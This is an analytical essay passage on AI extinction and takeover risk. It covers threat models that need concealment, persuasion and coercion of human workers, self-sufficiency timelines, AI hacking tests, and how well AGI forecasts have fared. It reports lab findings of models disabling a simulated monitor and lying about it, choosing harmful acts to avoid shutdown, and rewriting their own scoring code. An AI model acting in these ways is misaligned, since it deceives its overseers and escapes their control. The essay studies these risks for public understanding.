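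Disease came closer to threatening extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. At 99.9999%, about 8,000 would survive. The team still judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves when the pandemic began.

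Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But factories can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. An AI would have to arrange the production without international monitors stopping it.

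Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep going without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

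They found that extinction by AI would be very hard but not impossible. They also thought it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer supports research on AI safety but opposes halting AI development on these grounds, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

This is the closest thing to an engineering study of the Skynet scenario's worst ending. It includes figures for warheads, survivors and tonnes of gas, but these describe what it takes to kill people. It gives no amounts for the four needs, which describe the AI. Nobody can say how persuasive an AI would have to be or how many months it would have to stay hidden, so the needs can't be compared with the abilities of present models, and Vermeer gives no date.

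The study cannot supply a lower bound either. One workable route would be enough to show that extinction is possible, but showing that it is impossible before some date would require ruling out every route, including those that depend on technology nobody has invented. Finding that nuclear weapons would leave survivors rules out one route, but the number of others is unknown.

### Control without extinction

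The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, objected that people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. It pointed to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. By the group's figures, the raid killed 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then exterminate people by any method, over any length of time, or not at all.

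This is a good reply to anyone who takes RAND's result as reassurance about takeover. An AI with secure control could spend centuries finding the isolated communities that a pandemic had missed. It would not need to aim for extinction, and could let people keep running the power stations. Of Vermeer's four needs, only persuasion, concealment and control of physical systems would still matter at the start. The AI could control many of those systems through the people who operate them.

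The Rotterdam figure is much less useful as an estimate of what a takeover would require. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and was threatening to bomb another city. Germany also had soldiers and officials to run the occupation, and an AI would have to find substitutes for them. Without that army and those officials, killing 0.01% of the population would not have given Germany control. The occupation also ended after five years, whereas a takeover in the full sense has to last.

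### Self-sufficiency as a bound

One of the requirements Vermeer identifies, the ability to carry on without people, can be used to bound the date of extinction. Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone partly for this reason. If every human died, ordinary AI systems would soon lose electricity. To survive, they would have to repair power stations and the buildings that house their computers. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. In the long run, they would also have to cope with shortages, pollution from their own industry and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

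An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. So an AI that means to survive, and judges its own position correctly, will not exterminate humanity before then. Any true lower bound on the date of self-sufficiency is therefore also a lower bound on the date of deliberate extinction by such an AI. Self-sufficiency is a physical requirement, so people can compare it with existing machinery without having to define intelligence.

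The two conditions leave some cases that the bound does not cover. An AI might not care about its own survival, or might wrongly believe that it could manage alone. It might also expect its developers to delete it next week, in which case it would lose very little by dying along with everyone else.

Self-sufficiency could also come earlier than the word suggests, because Cotra's definition concerns what AI systems could do if people vanished, not what they do already. Suppose that robots can keep existing power stations running but nobody has yet automated a chip factory. If the chips in use would last five years, the AI systems are already self-sufficient if they could build an automated factory in three years, but not if it would take them six. Inspecting today's factories would not settle how long it would take. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work but people are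 unsure whether a self-sufficient AI population exists, because nobody is certain how easily the AI systems could replace the remaining human workers.

### Why the bound does not cover a takeover

Cotra thinks AI systems might plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects. Around 1900, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service governed more than 200 million people, with far more Indian clerks, police and soldiers working under them. Britain ruled India even though it could not have replaced those workers.

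In the first *Terminator* film, a survivor recalls that Skynet's machines kept some people as prisoners and made them load bodies for disposal. A real machine that started a nuclear war before it had robots, as Skynet did, would need prisoners to do much more than that.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, described a gentler version in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra. In this version, an AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thought this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he hoped people would not put up with it.

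The date of a takeover depends partly on whether people would tolerate it. Workers can refuse to work, as Indians did in their campaigns against British rule, and an AI that relied on human engineers for its electricity would be vulnerable to a strike. This dependence makes lasting control harder, but it doesn't set an earliest date for a takeover, because the AI might prevent a strike by paying people, frightening them or persuading them that its rule is in their interest.

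The number of people an AI needs also affects how easily it could secure their help. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute it. Cotra would worry much more if the figure fell to thousands or hundreds, since an AI might coerce that many people or find that many willing to defect. Tens of millions is only about 1% of humanity or less. But those workers depend on others for food, medicine and spare parts, so an AI could not simply keep them and kill the rest. Even so, a bound that applies only to killing the last person gives everyone else very little protection.

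### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Giving their views equal weight puts the chance within ten years at 25% or more.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about whether suitable robots already exist. Cotra estimates that factories make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she suspects these are not very useful mainly because their software is not good enough. If so, better AI would make existing robots more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the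 debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot. She also gave the usual answer, that robots can use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

Much of the difference between their forecasts comes from how many robots each thinks are enough, and from Lee's view that his forecast period has not begun because nobody has built a working prototype. Suppose factories make 10,000 adequate humanoid robots this year and double their output annually. In ten years they will be making about 10 million a year, and will have made about 20 million altogether. They will reach 100 million a year after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. Cotra said an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of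 bodies, which this rate of growth would supply within her ten years. Lee spoke of 100 million or a billion robots, and thought it would take ten to twenty years to get there from a working prototype, so the same growth rate fits both forecasts.

Lee put as much weight on repairs as on hands. Once production has settled, the number of robots at work is roughly

yearly output × working life in years

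so factories making 10 million robots a year could maintain 100 million if each lasted ten years, but only about 190,000 if each wore out in a week. A person can work for decades with food, rest and some medical care. Lee recalled visiting a university six years earlier to see small delivery robots that seemed to work well and looked ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he suspected that maintenance and thin profits were part of the reason. Waymo's driverless cars gave him a second example. He recalled that ten years ago their software handled 99% of situations correctly, and forecasters could not tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Those last steps meant cutting the failures a hundredfold.

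Such cases are a good reason to distrust short forecasts for machines, but they are weaker evidence about the period Cotra has in mind, when AI might do much of the engineering. She expects big increases in AI's general intelligence, with software and physical work being automated in parallel. She also doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities, because AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can.

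Lee then raised the problem of knowledge that nobody has written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies will train AI to do such work because it is profitable, so the knowledge will already be in the AI systems. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could use textbooks and experiments to work out what it was missing, though it would do the job badly at first.

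Cotra's first answer is convincing for chip factories, where demand is enormous, but less so for the thousands of ordinary jobs they depend on, such as Lee's examples of mining, logging and climbing telephone poles. If a machine does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Such automation may not even reduce the number of people the AI industry employs. If machines take over 99% of the work while output grows a hundredfold, the remaining 1% will take as many people as before. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will learn many leftover jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions together.

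All of this concerns robots made of metal and plastic, but Cotra also thinks that superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She said it was hard to put a very low upper limit on the probability of this. Lee thought such a technology might take decades to develop, but would not say that it could never exist. If it has, say, a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, then self-sufficient AI has at least that chance too, even if robot hands are still bad. A forecaster watching robot factories would see no sign of it. The lower bound on the date of extinction was attractive because it rested on power stations, mines and chip factories, but this possibility makes it unsafe to infer an earliest date from them.

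On the more ordinary route, Cotra and Lee largely agree about what would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots there are and what they can do. Lee would look especially at cost and ease of repair, and would think he was wrong if the number of robots rose rapidly, even if their hands were poor. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to improve noticeably within a couple of years, and would move her date later if they stagnated. She would also like somebody to map the whole chain of AI production and count how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. That count would come closer to measuring a requirement for extinction than anything forecasters now track.

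### What researchers have observed

While robots bear on whether an AI could survive alone, most experiments concern whether it could escape control in the first place. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that feature in accounts of how people might lose control. Three of them scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Some studies dealt with several properties, which gave 25 assessments:

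| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, or acting autonomously towards goals | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Learning an unintended goal in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how people score success | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
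| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the studies point towards the property but have serious limitations. It is not a probability. In the experiments on self-preservation, for example, researchers put models into invented crises in which a harmful act was the only way to avoid being shut down. Many models chose the harmful act, but they may have been solving a puzzle or playing a role. On reward hacking, Denison and colleagues found that models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at sometimes went on to rewrite the code that scored them. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training to stop it did not eliminate it.

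Uuk and colleagues' judgement on situational awareness seems to conflict with Bengio and colleagues' statement, eight months earlier, that leading models were starting to show it reliably in tests. The two groups differ partly because Uuk and colleagues wanted evidence that a model knows about itself, and a model that recognises a published test may simply remember the questions. They gave most weight to a study by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed tasks designed to distinguish self-knowledge from memory. With more generous scoring, their judgement changes to weakly plausible. The distinction matters less for someone monitoring an AI, because a model can distort a test it recognises, whether the recognition comes from memory or insight.

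Replication is disputed for a different reason. Pan and colleagues reported that models could copy themselves in an experiment. Black and colleagues tested the necessary steps in more realistic conditions and found that models could not complete them all. Bengio and colleagues mention one obstacle, the identity checks that cloud computing companies run before renting out machines.

The review covered only systems available by the middle of 2025. If METR's time horizon has doubled every 129 days since then, it had grown about twelvefold by the time the review appeared in October 2026. Bengio and colleagues' assessment, published in February, has also aged. They wrote that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require, and that existing systems posed no immediate risk of one. The time horizon METR measured for Mythos Preview in April does not show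 that the model could run a campaign against human opponents for months, but judgements about what AI agents cannot yet do go out of date quickly.

Even with perfect evidence on each property, we would still need to know how they combine. Suppose a takeover needs all eight, and each has a 90% chance of being present in some AI system by 2030. If they arrive together, because general intelligence brings all of them, the chance of having the full set is also 90%. If they are independent, it is 43%, and if one tends to be missing when the others are present, it could be as low as 20%. Uuk and colleagues declined to calculate an overall figure because there is no validated model of how the properties combine. It is also not known whether the full set would be enough for a takeover.

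### Breaking into computers

Hacking is the requirement with the clearest recent evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. British government researchers had reviewed the network's design for security and had not planted any way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

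Laplace's rule gives a model that has succeeded 12 times out of 12 a 13 in 14 chance (93%) of succeeding again, but only under the same conditions. The researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. As Thesis9 points out, the result does not show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously, advising that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

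Other tests found limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what models find difficult. Nobody can tell from zero scores on the elite challenges how far away the first success is.

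These results establish only part of Vermeer's second need, control of physical systems. An AI that can enter a company's network might be able to interfere with whatever the company runs from that network. But it would have to keep its access after people noticed and began disconnecting machines, and the test of Zero Energy had no defenders. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents can compromise real computers as well as simulated ones, but not that they can keep control of them.

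Researchers have also seen models undermine supervision in laboratory tests. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. None of the experiments or incidents described here shows an AI that formed a lasting aim of ruling or exterminating people, kept control of important physical systems against opposition, or could maintain its own power supply and chips. An AI might conceal such an aim, but an independent supply of power and chips would be much harder to hide, at least if it depended on robots and factories.

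Better experiments can fill only some of these gaps. Uuk and colleagues note that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because a responsible test would keep the AI away from the systems it might seize. Nobody can let an AI try to take over a country to find out how capable it has to be. Accidents like the one at Hugging Face provide more realistic evidence, but only after the safeguards have failed.

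## How dated predictions of AI have fared

Nobody can test a takeover in advance, but people have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. The accuracy of these predictions helps test the claim that predictions made without agreed criteria are unconstrained. If the claim is true, the errors should look random, and forecasters should do no better on precisely defined questions than on vague ones.

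A pattern in the errors would not be enough to show that forecasters know something about AI. Someone who says every year that AI is twenty years away makes very regular errors and may know nothing about AI. Forecasts are better evidence of knowledge if they respond sensibly to news, or come closer to the truth than a crude rule such as assuming that nothing will change.

### Ninety-five old dates

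Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave even odds of such AI arriving, or the median answer in a survey. When a prediction gave a date only for superintelligence, or for AI somewhat below human level, he used that date without adjustment.

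Predicted dates for the arrival of AI were scattered, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding dates after 2100, and found no sign that the predictions were converging. The time between each prediction and its predicted date was more regular. Over a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

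Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems too early without a clear path to it and anything later seems overconfident. He thought the median forecast had been getting later by about a year every year, which is what we would expect if nothing constrained the dates.

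The collection is not a fair sample of what experts believed, however. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong's method also counted a survey as a single entry, giving it no more weight than one enthusiast's remark. When Donald Michie surveyed British and American computer scientists in 1973, almost all of them correctly thought human-level computing was more than twenty years away.

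Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. It rested on a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered. The column they had read as "is this person an expert?" actually recorded how the person had arrived at the date. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) agreed, in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by who had made each prediction:

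| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, but the groups seem to differ. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that the AGI researchers knew more.

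There are also general reasons to doubt expert predictions about AI. Psychologists have found that expert judgement is best when people repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive in 1995 had to wait twenty-five years for one result. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop was far too optimistic, although Armstrong and colleagues thought it would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its time, since leading computer scientists wrote it and broke the problem down carefully. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade.

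All this comes from before modern AI. In 2012 people who wanted to date AGI had little to extrapolate except computing power.

### Metaculus's moving median

Metaculus has been asking about AGI since 2020, when Barnett (2020) wrote the stricter of its two questions, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. This is the question that requires the model Ferrari. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the median forecasts for 2021 to 2023, and stored copies of Metaculus' page supply later ones:

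| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 years |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 years |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 years |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | a little over 3 years |

The wait these forecasters predicted did not stay near twenty years, so they were not just repeating "about twenty years". But the easier Metaculus question looks more like a receding horizon. In July 2023 its median was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By October 2025 the median on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2027. Over those twenty-seven months, the predicted wait shortened by only six months.

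Large revisions are normal when forecasters start out unsure, so a nineteen-year shift in a predicted date doesn't by itself show that the date was baseless. In 2021 the forecasters gave even odds that AGI would arrive by 2049. By early 2025 they gave a 75% chance that it would arrive by April 2038, which implies at least a 75% chance by 2049. A perfectly consistent forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer will reach at least 75% at some point in between half and two thirds of cases. This is because the forecast has to rise to 100% whenever the event happens, and sometimes it rises a long way and then falls back.

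A consistent forecaster, however, cannot expect to revise a date in a particular direction, because anyone who expects to have an earlier date next year should adopt it now. The falls in the median from 2021 to 2023 are suspicious for this reason, though ChatGPT, which had seemed decades off in 2021, appeared during those years. The later moves are harder to explain by a simple bias. Someone who noticed the trend in early 2025 and predicted a further fall would have been wrong in October, when the median date had moved three and a half years later.

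Surveys of AI researchers provide better evidence that forecasters were responding to news. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Although researchers disagreed about how far away the milestones were, or understood them differently, they shortened the wait for each by about the same proportion, 37% for the first (from 38 years to 24) and 35% for full automation (from 142 to 93).

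Sarma and colleagues also find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence. The methods are less independent than they look, because forecasters read one another's work. Muehlhauser warned of this in 2016, when experts' dates matched well-known projections of computing power. The shift is fairly good evidence that forecasters learned something from recent AI progress, but much weaker evidence that their new dates are right.

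### Questions with known answers

Sharply defined questions about the near future allow a stricter test. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts on five benchmarks with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
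|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was wrong by an average of 10 points. OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores while the survey was open. Someone who took the updated scores and assumed no further progress would have been wrong by an average of 30 points, so the forecasters clearly knew something about the coming year's progress.

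The forecasters did worse on questions other than the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Forecasts can miss even when the question is precise. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 attempts, so this single miss could have been bad luck.

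Todd scored past forecasts in October 2026, and his results make bad luck a less likely explanation. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous eighteen months of progress most. AI researchers had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies expected it to be slightly faster. Todd reckoned that a person would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

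Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and these results favor that view, but he also listed his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The people in Epoch AI's survey had forecast the 2025 result almost exactly, with less information than Todd had. He thinks he gave too much weight to the chance that the fast progress since 2024 would slow down. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

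Forecasters did worst on mathematical discovery. In December 2024 a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the September solution holds, the median was wrong by 28 years on a question with a fairly clear answer, which is as bad as the scatter in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. Armstrong and Sotala had used famous unsolved problems as their example of something that requires new ideas and that nobody can date. Forecasters can measure their error when the question is clearly defined, but they still can't tell when a person or an AI will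 have the necessary idea.

In Todd's data and in the surveys, people mostly expected AI to gain abilities and revenue more slowly than it did, and Cotra's biological anchors erred in the same direction. But a forecaster who reacts by believing the boldest predictions will make the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

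Five predictions chosen for being high-profile are a poor sample. The Ledger also counts a prediction as a failure whether it comes true six months late or never, so its assessment of company leaders can be harsher than Todd's without contradicting his. Dario Amodei, for example, was wrong about when AI would write 90% of code. Whether a prediction comes true six months late or never matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for AI.

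### Grading AI 2027

Most predictions of AGI can't be checked until the predicted date arrives. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) can be checked earlier because its scenario includes figures for computing power, revenue and benchmark scores along the way. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. When they published it, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later.

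In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. They scored each measurable prediction by how fast progress had been relative to the scenario, so progress at half the predicted pace scored 50%. They found that the overall pace was about 65% and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including one that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order food, but few people would use them.

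The overall figure depends on how we average. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions concerned computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that these would not dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, but by then they had dropped some of the older predictions, so the increase alone does not show that AI progress had sped up.

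The scenario was less accurate about politics. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not appear to have happened, and its largest error was in how much public attention AI would get. It underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

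Lifland and colleagues estimate dates by lengthening the scenario's timeline to match the slower pace. An event twenty months into the scenario would take about 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 33 months at 60%. By this method, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 or early 2028. The forecasters were assessing their own predictions, but they had published the numbers in advance, and anyone can redo the calculation with a different average.

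Stretching the calendar means assuming that the rest of the scenario is as accurate as the part that has already happened. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended trends that were already visible. The later predictions depend on automated research leading quickly to superintelligence, which nobody has observed. Even if that step is impossible, the scenario could stay close to schedule until just before it.

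### What a good score is evidence for

In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 did slightly worse on their forecasts for 2025 than people who expected this later, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2025 results therefore give almost no reason to prefer one group's date to the other's. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 might both predict a FrontierMath score of 40%. An actual score of 40.7% would make both predictions successful, but it wouldn't help decide between their dates for AGI.

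Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as examples. Erdil gives a later date more because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI than because he expects slow progress on them. Accurate benchmark forecasts show skill at forecasting the supply, but they don't test a forecaster's estimate of the requirement, which the date also depends on.

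Short-range results can still refute some views. Anyone who doubted AGI because they expected language models to stop improving by 2025 has lost that reason. The November 2026 report on Anthropic's progress also surprised Lifland and colleagues, who calculated that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. Even if the model is inaccurate, its forecasts are specific enough to be shown clearly wrong.

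Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that they then inferred too much from the surprise. The report concerned the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence much later accept that AI research may soon be automated, but think the next step will be slow, for example because AI companies will have to collect data on work in other fields. Faster research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds about that step. This is a strong objection to treating the report as evidence about every later milestone. It is a weaker objection to predicting an earlier date for automated research itself, and anyone who already expected the next step to be quick should now expect superintelligence sooner too.

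The forecasting panel's experts put AGI around 2050. If their one-year forecasts have underestimated progress, it is reasonable to move that date earlier to the extent that they based it on the rate of progress they expected, but not if they based it on obstacles that one-year questions do not measure.

Better forecasters alone would not solve the problem either. Alexander (2026) claims in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He wants researchers to find out how quickly this success declines on other kinds of question, including conditional ones about what would follow if something else happened. Nobody yet knows how much of a forecaster's skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting an event that has never happened.

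Researchers would need many long-range forecasts with known results to judge how reliable such forecasts are, and Sarma and colleagues report that the field has too few. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. If 20 of them happen, the forecaster's estimates were very probably too low. But if the forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving next year, the outcome of that one forecast would show little about whether 10% was the right figure. Forecasts of intermediate steps can supply more results, but they help only if there is good reason to think that those steps lead to AGI.

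Sarma and colleagues also point out that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum score within two years of release, so forecasters keep losing the measures on which they have a track record. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of the most influential forecasting models and compare their predictions with what happens, as scientists do with climate models. Language models drafted most of the review, and some early drafts cited papers that did not exist, though the team says it checked every reference. The review's complaint about missing results is still easy to confirm, since no forecast of AGI has yet come true by a definition most forecasters accept.

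The record of takeover predictions is biased in a way that better scoring cannot correct. People can freely compile that record only if no AI has taken lasting control of the world, so every predicted date in it will either have passed without a takeover or still lie in the future. This would be true whether the danger was always tiny or people have so far been lucky.
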